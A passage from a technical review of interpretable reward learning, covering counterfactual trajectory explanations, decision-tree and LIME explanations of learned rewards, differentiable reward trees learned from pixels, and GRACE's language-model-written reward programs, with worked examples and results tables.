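| Proximity | Similar behaviour | Distance between the closest matching steps, where one cell of separation counts 1.5 and a different action 0.5 |
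| Diversity | Something the viewer has not seen yet | Differences from earlier pairs in length, starting time and whether the alternative scores higher or lower |
| State importance | A start where the choice matters | How strongly the policy prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | An alternative that a policy trained on the reward might produce | The alternative's average reward minus the original's |
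| Sparsity | Little to compare | Total length of the two trajectories |

The swerving car has a validity of 2 and a realisticness of −2. The algorithm rescales each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. No pair does well on every criterion. Longer and less similar trajectories leave more room for a difference in reward, so pairs with high validity tend to score worse on proximity and sparsity.

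### Searching for good pairs

The more thorough of the two generators adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which judges a move by trying out many random continuations. It takes a state from the original trajectory and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a partly built alternative to extend, favouring those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
2. It adds one action, which may be the decision to stop.
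3. It continues with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. It scores the finished pair on the six criteria and credits that score to every choice that led to it.

After ten rounds, the algorithm takes the best action and restarts the search from the resulting state, repeating this until the alternative trajectory ends. It skips actions the policy would almost never take. It runs the whole search from every state in the original trajectory and keeps the best pair.

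The generator that needs less computation, called deviate and continue, makes three deviations from the original trajectory. For each one, it draws an action from the policy, and draws again if that action would lead to the same state as before. It then follows the policy, with a 55% chance of ending at each step. It also tries every starting state and keeps the best result.

Wehner and colleagues compared both with random alternatives on 1,000 explanations each, using a different random set of criterion weights every time.

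| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

At these speeds, 1,000 explanations take about four hours with tree search and 40 seconds with random alternatives. Tree search is worth the extra time if people will read the explanations, because their time is scarcer than the computer's. The short length of the trajectories is a bigger concern. One reason for using trajectories was to show behaviour over several steps, but the best-scoring pairs last fewer than three steps on average. That is long enough to show the agent approaching someone, but too short to show a plan for rescuing several people.

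### A network in place of the reader

The test used a small grid representing a burning building with seven people to rescue. In each run of 75 steps, the agent earned a true reward of 10 for each person it rescued and 1 for each step it spent using a fire extinguisher. A policy trained on this reward produced 1,000 demonstrations, and AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, learned a reward from them.

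Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a four-layer neural network instead of on people. They trained the network on 800 explanations and measured how well it could predict the learned reward of trajectories it had not seen. The network received only 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved, the average distance to the nearest person and the number of steps spent next to a wall. They trained it to predict both the average reward of each trajectory and the difference within each pair, to imitate a person who learns from contrasts as well as from single examples.

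The test set mixed explanations from all three generators. Networks trained on tree-search explanations predicted the reward best, those trained on deviate-and-continue explanations did significantly worse, and those trained on random alternatives did much worse still. The correlation between predicted and actual reward never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in the reward.

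Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, which have quite different implications:

- The 46 features may have discarded information, since they summarize a whole trajectory and lose the details of single states. A person watching the trajectories might then learn more than the network did.
- The explanations may have been too few, or may have missed some kinds of situation. More of them would then help.
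- The reward itself was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike. In that case no short description could match it, and a low correlation would be a correct finding about the reward.

Training the same network on many thousands of ordinary trajectories with their rewards could help narrow this down. If the correlation stayed near 0.60, better explanations could not help a reader limited to those features.

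Noise may also distort which explanations people see. Of 30 random sets of criterion weights, the most informative gave validity and proximity weights of about 0.98 each. Those weights favour pairs that look alike but receive different rewards. If the reward is noisy, these pairs may simply show where the noise is greatest. Such a pair is good evidence that the reward is erratic, but a viewer may instead invent a rule to explain the difference.

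Potential shaping causes a similar problem. In the earlier A-B-G example, stepping from A to B and waiting in A earn the same reward under the original function, but 0.8 and −0.1 under the equivalent shaped one. Comparing the discounted returns of complete trajectories would remove the discrepancy, but the sparsity criterion pushes the search towards short trajectories.

The experiment covered one learned reward in one environment, so its lessons about the criteria are tentative. Across the 30 sets, a high weight on validity was associated with more informative explanations, while a high weight on sparsity made little difference or was slightly harmful. A network can easily process 46 features, but people can keep track of only a few differences at once, so Wehner and colleagues warn against applying the sparsity result to people.

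### Fitting a simpler model

J. Russell and E. Santos took the other approach in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). According to Michaud and colleagues, they fitted decision trees to a given reward and then ranked the features in two ways. This was early work in a small field, and in 2022 *Reward Learning with Trees* still repeated an assessment that explaining rewards was "less developed" than other parts of explainable reinforcement learning.

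A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a person ahead?", that ends in a predicted reward. Gini importance measures how much a feature contributes to the whole tree. It adds up how much each question about that feature reduces the variation in reward among the examples it sorts, weighted by the number of those examples.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes the reward near a single state s. It makes up many similar states z, asks the reward network to score them, and fits a weighted sum to the scores:

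choose w and b to minimize Σ k(z) × (R(z) − b − w · φ(z))²

Here φ(z) is the list of features of z, and k(z) is larger for states closer to s. The fitted weights w are the explanation. We can read them like the weights of a linear reward, but they apply only near s.

Russell and Santos claimed that people can trust a ranking of features by importance as an explanation of the reward if the rankings near individual states largely match the overall ranking. This is a sensible check for a reward that follows different rules in different places. But it compares only the order of the features, and a reward can pass it while being badly wrong.

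### The dog without an owner

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a car that learns from drivers who always stop for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog on its own, so they do not determine what the reward should be when one appears.

Suppose the network correctly gives driving on a reward of 0 when the road is clear and −10 when a person is ahead, but wrongly gives it +5 when a dog is ahead without a person. We then fit a decision tree with a single split, on whether a person is ahead, to 10,000 moments of driving.

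| Situation | Moments in the sample | Reward network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Person ahead, with or without a dog | 990 | −10 | −10 |
| Dog ahead, no person | 10 | +5 | 0.01 |

The tree accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the network's reward and is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the car would earn a bonus for driving at a dog. A second question about dogs would fix this, but it would improve the fit by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a procedure that favors small trees would probably leave it out.

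The ranking check does not help here either. Even with the second question, Gini importance puts the person far ahead of the dog, because so few moments involve a dog alone. If LIME weights the four combinations of person and dog equally, it fits −12.5 for a person and +2.5 for a dog. Ranked by size, these weights give the same order as before, so the explanation passes even though the dog's weight has the wrong sign.

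LIME reveals the mistake to anyone who checks the sign of the coefficient. It can do this even when explaining a moment on a clear road, because it generates nearby states instead of relying on the recordings. The tree could also have revealed the mistake if it had been fitted to equal numbers of examples from each situation, but somebody would first have to know which situations to include.

Michaud and colleagues studied the network directly because a simplified model may not capture the reward's failures. A high average fit on ordinary data is weak evidence that it captures them. A more demanding test would measure the fit on states visited by a policy trained on the reward. That policy would be rewarded for finding lone dogs, so the case in the rare row of the table would become common and the tree's errors would show up in the average.

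### Using local explanations to find errors

Mahmud and colleagues tested whether explaining a learned reward in familiar states can expose its errors in unfamiliar ones. They learned rewards from ranked trajectories in five small simulated tasks with named features and known true rewards. As they added more rankings of the same kind, accuracy in new situations levelled off at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

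Their method keeps a range of rewards that fit the rankings. It explains the most likely reward at a state from the training data, and a tester approves or rejects the explanation. If the tester rejects it, the method shows an explanation from another candidate reward, and the tester picks the better explanation. The method then discards or marks down rewards whose explanations look wrong. In the dog example, a tester can reject a reward that gives dogs no weight of their own, even without ever seeing a dog alone.

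The table shows the true return of policies trained on the resulting rewards. The dog and lava tasks used linear rewards, while the road task used a neural network. The training data for the lava task contained no lava.

| Explanations shown to the tester | Dog task | Lava task | Choosing a safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 |
| Gradients with their signs | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 |
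| LIME | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 |
| Gradients without signs | −15.60 | −5.50 | −4.51 |
| (Policy trained on the true reward) | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 |

Without signs, the explanations correctly marked dogs as important but did not show whether dogs raised or lowered the reward. Feedback on these explanations produced a much worse policy than no feedback. The gradient map of Michaud and colleagues also did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the reward.

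For a linear reward, LIME and the signed gradient are identical. On the road task, where they differ, LIME did worse than signed gradients when the tester could only choose between two explanations. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of many neighbouring states, which lets an error in the feedback spread. When the tester supplied the exact correct explanation, LIME's score rose to −4.29, close to the −4.08 of signed gradients. In a coin-collecting task, LIME matched the best possible return with either kind of feedback, so neither method is clearly better overall.

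All of this depended on having an input called "dog" or "lava". The method can correct the weight on a named feature that never varied in the training data, but it has no obvious way to show a tester that a pixel-based network has no representation of dogs.

### Checking an explanation against the network

To generate pairs of trajectories, an algorithm has to return the environment to an earlier state and try something else. This is usually possible in a simulator, but not on a real road or in a hospital ward. The method of Wehner and colleagues also requires a policy trained on the reward and a measure of similarity, which they tuned for their grid by comparing its results with their own judgement. Its advantage is that a person can simply watch the trajectories, so the features needed names only for the automated test.

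Fitting a stand-in tree requires only a collection of states and the network's reward for each, not a simulator, but people can understand the tree's tests only if the features mean something. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a case where the features were pixels. Liu and colleagues fitted trees with a small linear model at each end point to networks that estimate the long-run value of actions, rather than to rewards. For the game Flappy Bird, each input image had 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 features. The researchers could group pixels into patches to show which areas mattered, but a test of a patch's brightness is much harder to interpret than a test of the distance to the next obstacle.

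Trees are easier to check than pairs of contrasting trajectories. A tree predicts a reward for every state, so researchers can measure how closely it agrees with the network, called its fidelity, on as many states as they like. Liu and colleagues compared the fidelity of their trees with that of five other kinds, and theirs came first in only one of three environments, so the choice of tree also needs testing. With a pair of trajectories, the two rewards are correct because they come directly from the network, but a viewer may infer the wrong rule from them. Measuring that error requires a viewer or a substitute for one.

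The substitute model that Wehner and colleagues used predicts the reward from 46 named features, so its correlation of 0.60 measures its fidelity to the reward. That score is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a reward from AIRL with a small tree, which is far less flexible than a four-layer network. But the substitute learned from only 800 pairs, while someone fitting a tree could query the reward network millions of times.

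Fidelity also measures only how well the explanation matches the network. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, imagined a cycle in which people use explanations to find a flaw and then provide new demonstrations to correct it. To do this, they need to know what the demonstrator wanted, which even a perfect description of the learned reward may not show. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. A learned reward might give that distance almost no weight. A faithful explanation would show the low weight, but not whether the person didn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright.

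The robot built by Merker and colleagues looks for ambiguity in the demonstrations rather than in the reward. It compares how much each named feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a policy either pursues or ignores that feature. For example, if the distance to a laptop varies as much as it would under a policy that ignores it, the robot reports that it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. Merker and colleagues report that these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests. A language model helps choose which features to ask about, but the reward is a weighted sum of listed features, so the robot cannot ask about anything missing from the list.

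## Can a readable decision tree be learned straight from images?

A tree fitted to a reward network can be easy to read and still miss what the network does, as in the dog example. Using the tree itself as the reward avoids this problem, because the reader sees the function that will train the policy. But a tree small enough to read may be too simple to train a good policy, and its tests may be hard to interpret when the input is an image.

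### Trees over named variables

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned reward trees from preferences over trajectories. Each internal node tests one variable against a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 5.84. These tests lead to a leaf, which holds a single reward. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of states and actions and can be written as a rule.

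Gradient methods cannot adjust these thresholds, because a tiny change in one usually moves no recorded step to a different leaf. Bewley and Lecue build the tree in stages instead:

1. They estimate a return for each trajectory from the comparisons.
2. They divide each return equally among the trajectory's steps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall in it.
3. They add whichever split most improves the fit, and repeat this up to a size limit.
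4. They remove splits again and keep the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size.

Suppose a leaf contains 15 steps from a trajectory worth 1 point per step and 5 steps from a trajectory worth 0. The leaf's reward is 15/20, or 0.75.

Dividing the return equally gives credit to everything that happened in a good trajectory, which can cause causal confusion. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a randomly placed goal, and 62 people supplied the preferences without being told the environment's own reward. Some of the resulting policies drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind the car. This behavior could be traced to the tree, which correctly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal but also penalized leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line. In most of the recorded successes, the goal had been in front of the car, so driving straight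 was correlated with success.

*Reward Learning with Trees* applied an improved version to three simulated jet-flying tasks, with preferences generated from known true rewards. Losses in return are given here as a percentage of the gap between using the true reward and acting at random. The median losses on the three tasks were 12%, 4% and 5% for trees of about 20 leaves, and 0%, −3% and 1% for neural networks. The negative figure means that the learned reward led to a slightly higher return than the true one.

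The best tree for chasing another aircraft had 17 leaves. One of its thresholds was an altitude of 50, exactly the height below which the true reward imposes a heavy penalty. But the tree missed the ideal following distance of 20, because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. The researchers traced the low reward for flying below 50 to 49 comparisons in the data, each between a trajectory that dipped below that altitude and one that visited the neighbouring leaf instead. The second trajectory won every time.

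In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) describe working with aerospace engineers to define the 30 features available to the trees in these tasks. These features included everything the true rewards depended on, so the algorithm only had to choose among them.

### Why one-variable tests fail on pixels

When the input is an image, a one-variable test compares the brightness of one pixel with a threshold. A ball one pixel wide could be anywhere on an 84 by 84 screen, so a tree might need 7,056 tests to find it, and a reader wouldn't recognize any of them as a test for a ball. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel could also change which leaf it reaches.

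A node could test a weighted sum of all the pixels instead. Bewley and colleagues avoided such tests because rules that combine many features are "far harder to interpret in high dimensions". Images are a partial exception because their weights can be displayed as a picture. A person may recognize a stroke or a curve in the 784 pixel weights of a small image, whereas even thirty weights on altitudes, angles and speeds make a confusing list.

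### Soft routing

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, built reward trees from such nodes. A simple node computes the probability of sending an input x to the left:

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how close the branch probabilities are to 0 or 1. Each input goes down both branches in proportion to these probabilities, so the reward changes smoothly with each weight and backpropagation can train the whole tree at once.

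For video games, Kalra and Brown replaced the weighted sum with a small network. Its one convolutional layer slides small filters across the image to detect a pattern wherever it occurs, and the network then takes a weighted sum of the filters' outputs.

They tried two kinds of leaf. With the first, a person lists the possible rewards and each leaf learns a probability for each. With the second, a person gives only a minimum and a maximum, and each leaf learns a value in between. The tree's reward is an average over all the leaves:

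r(x) = Σ P(leaf) × reward(leaf)

P(leaf) is the product of the probabilities along the path to that leaf. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the nodes and leaves until preferred trajectories have higher total rewards.

Suppose the root sends a frame left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The left node assigns probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 to leaves with rewards 1 and 0, and the right node assigns probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 to leaves with rewards 0 and 0.5. The averaged reward is 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. All four leaves have nonzero probability, so a reader has no single path to follow.

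After training, one can use the reward of the most likely leaf instead of the average over all leaves. In this example, that leaf has a probability of 0.42 and a reward of 1, and two decisions explain how the frame reached it. But if the root's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.4, a leaf with a reward of 0.5 becomes the most likely. The single-leaf reward then falls from 1 to 0.5, while the averaged reward falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

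The path to the most likely leaf can also be misleading. If the root sends a frame left with probability 0.55 and the left-hand node splits it evenly, each left-hand leaf gets 0.275. A right-hand leaf that receives 90% of the remaining 0.45 gets 0.405, making it the most likely leaf even though the root gave the left branch the higher probability.

### Heat maps and traces

Kalra and Brown used two kinds of picture to show what a node responds to. One was an activation heat map, which they made by starting with a blank image, switching each pixel on and off, and recording the change in the routing probability. In a simple node, switching on a pixel adds that pixel's weight to the sum, so the map is effectively a picture of the weights. It describes the node's behaviour on every image, whereas a gradient map of an ordinary network describes the network's behaviour only near one image. The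 heat map of a convolutional node lacks this advantage because the effect of one pixel depends on the pixels around it.

A trace is a row of many states, sorted by their probability of going left at a node. The viewer compares the two ends of the row to work out what the node separates. This works with any kind of node, but the viewer has to guess the rule from examples.

### CartPole and silent misalignment

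In CartPole, a cart slides along a track and has to keep a pole balanced on top. The true reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. A random policy produced the training trajectories, and the true reward determined the preferences between them. The reward models received only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The tree had three nodes and four leaves.

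Kalra and Brown trained policies from the usual starting position near the centre, and again from the edge of the permitted track. The highest possible return was 200.

| Reward used to train the policy | Average return, usual start | Average return, edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, averaged over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, likeliest leaf only | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
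| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The single-leaf tree's routing maps depended mostly on the pole's angle and had no boundary at the track limit of 2.4 units in either direction, although the tree looks perfect from the usual start. Under a random policy, the pole nearly always falls before the cart runs off the track, so the comparisons contained almost no information about the limit. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*: the reward is wrong, but the policy trained on it behaves well, so watching the policy doesn't reveal the problem. Michaud and colleagues' hidden-goal reward was also silently misaligned in the world with two goals.

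Kalra and Brown see it as an advantage of the tree that they could find its flaw before training a policy, whereas they found the network's flaw only by training one. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because anyone can plot a reward with two inputs as a map, as Fu and colleagues did for their maze, and the map would also show a missing boundary. Justifying the tree requires a case where the reward can't be plotted.

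### Handwritten digits

The next tests used grids in which every cell contained a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit. The true reward was the digit's value, so a cell showing a 3 was worth 3. The models again learned from preferences derived from the true reward and never received the value of an individual digit. The table gives the return of the resulting policies as a share of the best possible return, when each leaf learns a value between a minimum and a maximum.

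| Digits in the grid | Nodes | Leaves | Tree, likeliest leaf | Tree, averaged | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 99.98% | 98.2% |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 95.27% | 98.06% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 15 | 16 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The leaves that chose from a list of rewards did much worse, reaching 71.7% with four digits. Each ended up with either 0 or 3, so the tree never output the middle values when it used a single leaf.

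The four-digit tree is the best example here of a readable reward learned from pixels. Its root separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, using pixels near the bottom centre. One node below it responds to the vertical stroke of a 1 and the curves of a 2. The other uses the left-hand curve of a 0 and the point in the middle of a 3. Each leaf's reward is close to the value of one digit.

The task suited the method, though. Each digit sits in roughly the same place in its picture, so a fixed weight for each pixel can pick out its strokes, and the tree had exactly as many leaves as there were digits. With ten digits, Kalra and Brown could see some trends but found it hard to tell how the tree routed each picture. The root roughly separates upright shapes from round ones, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s can take either branch depending on the handwriting, so a reader has to follow a 3 through both halves of the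 tree to find its reward.

The single-leaf reward also differed more from the averaged one. On new comparisons, using only the most likely leaf reduced accuracy from 96.49% to 94.10% with four digits, and from 90.83% to 81.78% with ten. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth ten would have 1,024 leaves and 1,023 nodes, each with its own picture to interpret.

### Missing bricks and a yellow flash

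For Atari, Kalra and Brown reused the ranked playthroughs and four-frame input from T-REX, so the preferences again came from known true scores. They trained small trees with convolutional nodes and looked at the first and last frames of each node's trace.

In Breakout, the root node sent frames with many missing bricks to the left branch and frames with few to the right. The tree rewarded missing bricks, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is the event that scores. They regard this as another silent misalignment, because a policy that removes bricks to earn the learned reward also scores points.

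However, the two rewards can rank players differently. Suppose a reward gives 1 per step for each missing brick. A player who removes 10 bricks at once and keeps the ball in play for another 90 steps earns 900, while one who removes 20 bricks just before the last 10 steps earns 200, despite scoring twice as much. Potential shaping cannot explain this difference.

The Beam Rider tree had a more obvious fault. One node gave a reward of 1 to frames in which a shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to frames in which it had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow both when a shot hits an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown concluded that the tree had associated the flash with losing a life. Policies trained on the reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

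Policies trained on the T-REX network did the same, so the bad behaviour was not specific to trees. Kalra and Brown had seen a warning in the tree before they trained any policies. But the warning rests on a handful of frames, and several things change on the screen when a ship explodes. Recolouring the flash and running the edited frames through the node would test their explanation directly, as Atrey and colleagues did for explanations of policies.

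The traces also showed that some leaves were never used. In Breakout, each of the two lower nodes sent every frame to its left-hand leaf, so the tree used only two of its four leaves. Kalra and Brown therefore trained a second set of trees with a penalty that pushes each node to send about half its input each way. The penalty brings the unused leaves into use, but it also discourages a node from specializing in a rare event, such as the moment a ball hits a brick.

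### Rewards that train well and rewards that can be traced

The next table shows the game scores of policies trained on each version. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few lucky runs affect it less.

| Reward used to train the policy | Breakout, interquartile mean | Breakout, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
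| Tree, averaged | 12.8 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 237.2 |
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 16.6 | 50.0 | 64.1 | 189.4 |
| Tree with penalty, averaged | 29.3 | 83.5 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| Tree with penalty, likeliest leaf | 15.0 | 51.5 | 7.6 | 107.6 |
| T-REX network | 48.9 | 58.3 | 254.9 | 323.1 |

By interquartile mean, no tree scored close to the network in either game. The penalty on uneven routing helped the averaged tree in Breakout but hurt it in Beam Rider. All the scores were low. The Beam Rider policy in the original T-REX study scored about ten times the network's mean here, so something other than the choice of a tree limited these policies' performance.

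Kalra and Brown see a tension in their results between rewards that train good policies and rewards that a reader can trace. An averaged reward changes gradually, so it can reward a policy for getting closer to something good. They suspect that a single-leaf reward gives the policy too little guidance, because it stays flat until the input crosses into another leaf.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Averaging did better in three of the four Atari comparisons by interquartile mean, but in only two by ordinary mean. In CartPole, the single leaf did slightly better. The clearest support comes from the larger digit grids, where using a single leaf lowered return by 3 to 4 percentage points, though part of that drop may be due to lower accuracy rather than a lack of guidance.

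One compromise is to train the policy on the averaged reward and read the single-leaf version. This has the same fidelity problem as the fitted tree, because the reader sees a different reward from the one that trained the policy. Jenner and Gleave's simplified rewards preserve the original ranking of policies, but averaging the leaves and choosing the most likely one are not guaranteed to give the same ranking.

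### Is a tree of convolutional filters readable?

Part of the tree is readable. It has three nodes and four leaves, so the single-leaf reward can take at most four values, and a reader can collect the frames that receive each one. An ordinary reward network doesn't divide frames into such a short list of cases.

The nodes are harder to interpret because a label like "many bricks missing" is a person's guess about what a small network detects, whereas "altitude below 50" in the aircraft trees is the test the tree applies. The way the tree combines its decisions is interpretable by design, but each decision still needs a post-hoc explanation. A deeper tree needs more of these explanations, and one mistake near the root changes the meaning of everything below it. Simplifying the nodes doesn't solve this for images. *POETREE* (2022), which learns soft trees as policies, makes a node readable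 by keeping only its largest weight, which on an image would bring back the one-pixel test.

Repeating the training would also show whether it produces the same tree. *CDT* (2020) checked this for policies by comparing the weights of two trees trained under the same settings. If two reward trees predict the preferences equally well but split the frames differently, a reader shouldn't put much trust in either tree's splits.

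### Trees from demonstrations, and later work

All the reward trees described so far were learned from preferences. An earlier example from IRL proper, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), used named variables. It used regression trees to combine the relevant features from a large collection of simple ones into a reward. On simulated highway driving, the resulting policy disagreed with a law-abiding demonstrator's choices 22.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the method of Abbeel and Ng. One version of a rival method, which built features from trees of depth five, matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the demonstrator did not do. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) still described the literature on automatically learning compact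 rewards as limited.

In principle, a soft tree could also learn from image demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm requires only a way to calculate how each weight affects each state's reward, which is as easy for a soft tree as for an ordinary network. Kalra and Brown also note that other researchers have converted demonstrations into comparisons. The difficulty is more likely to be in interpreting the learned tree. Demonstrations leave potential shaping undetermined, so a tree with four leaves might use some of them to represent reward differences that don't affect which policy is best.

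Direct successors from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls the interpretability of reward models an open challenge. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues learn rewards for text from preferences through named concepts, without a tree. Recent work on trees has focused on policies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) examines the trade-off between a policy tree's simplicity and its return. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models trained on images and text so that nobody has to design the tree's features by hand. A reward tree could use the same approach. Its one-variable tests would then be meaningful again, if the model's features included whatever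 the reward depends on.

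## Can a reward be written as code or built from features people teach?

A decision tree sorts states into leaves, so it handles counting and arithmetic clumsily and cannot store information from earlier steps. A short program can do all three. Programs are hard to learn by gradient methods because a small edit to a line of code usually breaks it or changes nothing, but language models can now generate sensible edits.

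Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to carry out IRL in this way. Earlier systems that wrote rewards as code needed a description of the task or access to the true reward. GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code) needs only demonstrations and some trajectories from a random policy:

1. The language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a reward.
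2. The algorithm scores each function with the AIRL loss, which measures how well the function separates the expert's states from the others.
3. It picks functions to revise, favouring high scorers, and sends the model their source code, some states they scored badly and the rewards they gave.
4. The model writes corrected versions, and the algorithm keeps the best functions, old or new.
5. After many rounds, a policy trains on the best function. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, and the search resumes.

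The last step gives GRACE the same safeguard as AIRL, because any flaw the policy exploits shows up in the next round's examples. Sapora and colleagues used this step only in tasks with simulated bodies and judged it unnecessary in the other two settings.

When a reward function separated the states well but a policy trained on it still failed, the researchers showed the model whole demonstrations and told it to make the reward rise steadily along them. This fixed a policy that had been getting stuck on a task that involved opening two doors. But the slope of such a reward then partly reflects what the researchers required, as with the penalties in guided cost learning, rather than what the demonstrator wanted.

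### How well the programs train policies

The first tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual bodies learn to move. The program received a list of unnamed numbers describing the body, and the true reward was known but hidden from the search. The table gives average true returns over five runs.

| Task | Trained on true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | AIRL with 200 demonstrations |
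|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6512 |

GRACE did much better than AIRL on Ant and worse on Humanoid, while the differences on the other two tasks were small compared with the variation between runs. Sapora and colleagues suspect that Humanoid's state has too many numbers for the language model to reason about as text. The model wrote helper code to handle the raw numbers by comparing the average and spread of each one in expert and non-expert states. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the model.

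The second setting was BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". The true rewards were again known. GRACE learned each reward from eight demonstrations generated by a program that solves the levels. The comparison method, GAIL, received 2,000 demonstrations and trains a classifier against a policy, much as AIRL does. The table gives success rates for a selection of tasks.

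| Task | Trained on true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Put two balls in the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

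Training on GRACE's learned programs can work better than training on the true reward, because the true reward is given only on success, while the programs can also reward progress. The comparison with GAIL somewhat favors GRACE, since GAIL's classifier had to work from pictures of the grid and GRACE's programs did not.

The researchers designed the three new levels themselves, in case the language model had seen the published ones, and possibly their code, during its training. The results do little to settle that worry, because training on even the true reward did not produce a competent policy on two of the new levels, and on the third GRACE reached less than half the success rate of the true reward.

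The last setting was AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, with three tasks in its Clock app. People provided 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight of each of two stopwatch tasks. The learned rewards separated expert states from the rest perfectly, but about 800 of the non-expert trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a function that only recognised the Clock app would get most of them right. Sapora and colleagues report policy performance only as a training curve averaged over the three tasks.

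### What the programs receive as input

In BabyAI, the state gives three whole numbers for each cell of the grid: the type of object, its colour, and extra information such as which way the agent is facing. On the phone, the state is a structured text file listing the buttons and labels on the screen, including which tab is selected. The developers of the simulator and the app had therefore already turned pixels into objects and buttons. The language model could use images when writing these programs, but the programs never received images as input.

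Sapora and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a reward for "navigate to the cat" would require hand-written code that recognises a cat from pixel values. They suggest letting the program call a pretrained object detector or making one part of it a small neural network. A reader could then follow the program's logic but would have to trust that the detector or network recognises cats correctly, much as a reader of Kalra and Brown's Atari trees has to guess what each convolutional node detects.

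Names can be wrong even when the input is tidy. An early BabyAI program translated "yellow" into colour code 3, which is purple. The language model had corrected the mistake by the tenth round of the search, after seeing examples that the program got wrong. Without examples involving those colours, the mistake would not have shown up in the score.

### Reading two of the programs

The reward for setting a timer is about 220 lines long. It works roughly as follows:

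- Read the requested duration from the instruction.
- Give 0.2 if the Timer tab is selected.
- Compare the digits on the screen with the requested digits, from left to right, and give up to 0.7 more for the share that match before the first mistake.
- Give 100 if all the digits match, even if the timer has not started.

This clearly shows what the reward encourages, and a reader can check it for loopholes. For example, a policy that stopped partway would collect at most 0.9 per step, or 18 over a 20-step episode, so it could not earn more by stalling than by finishing.

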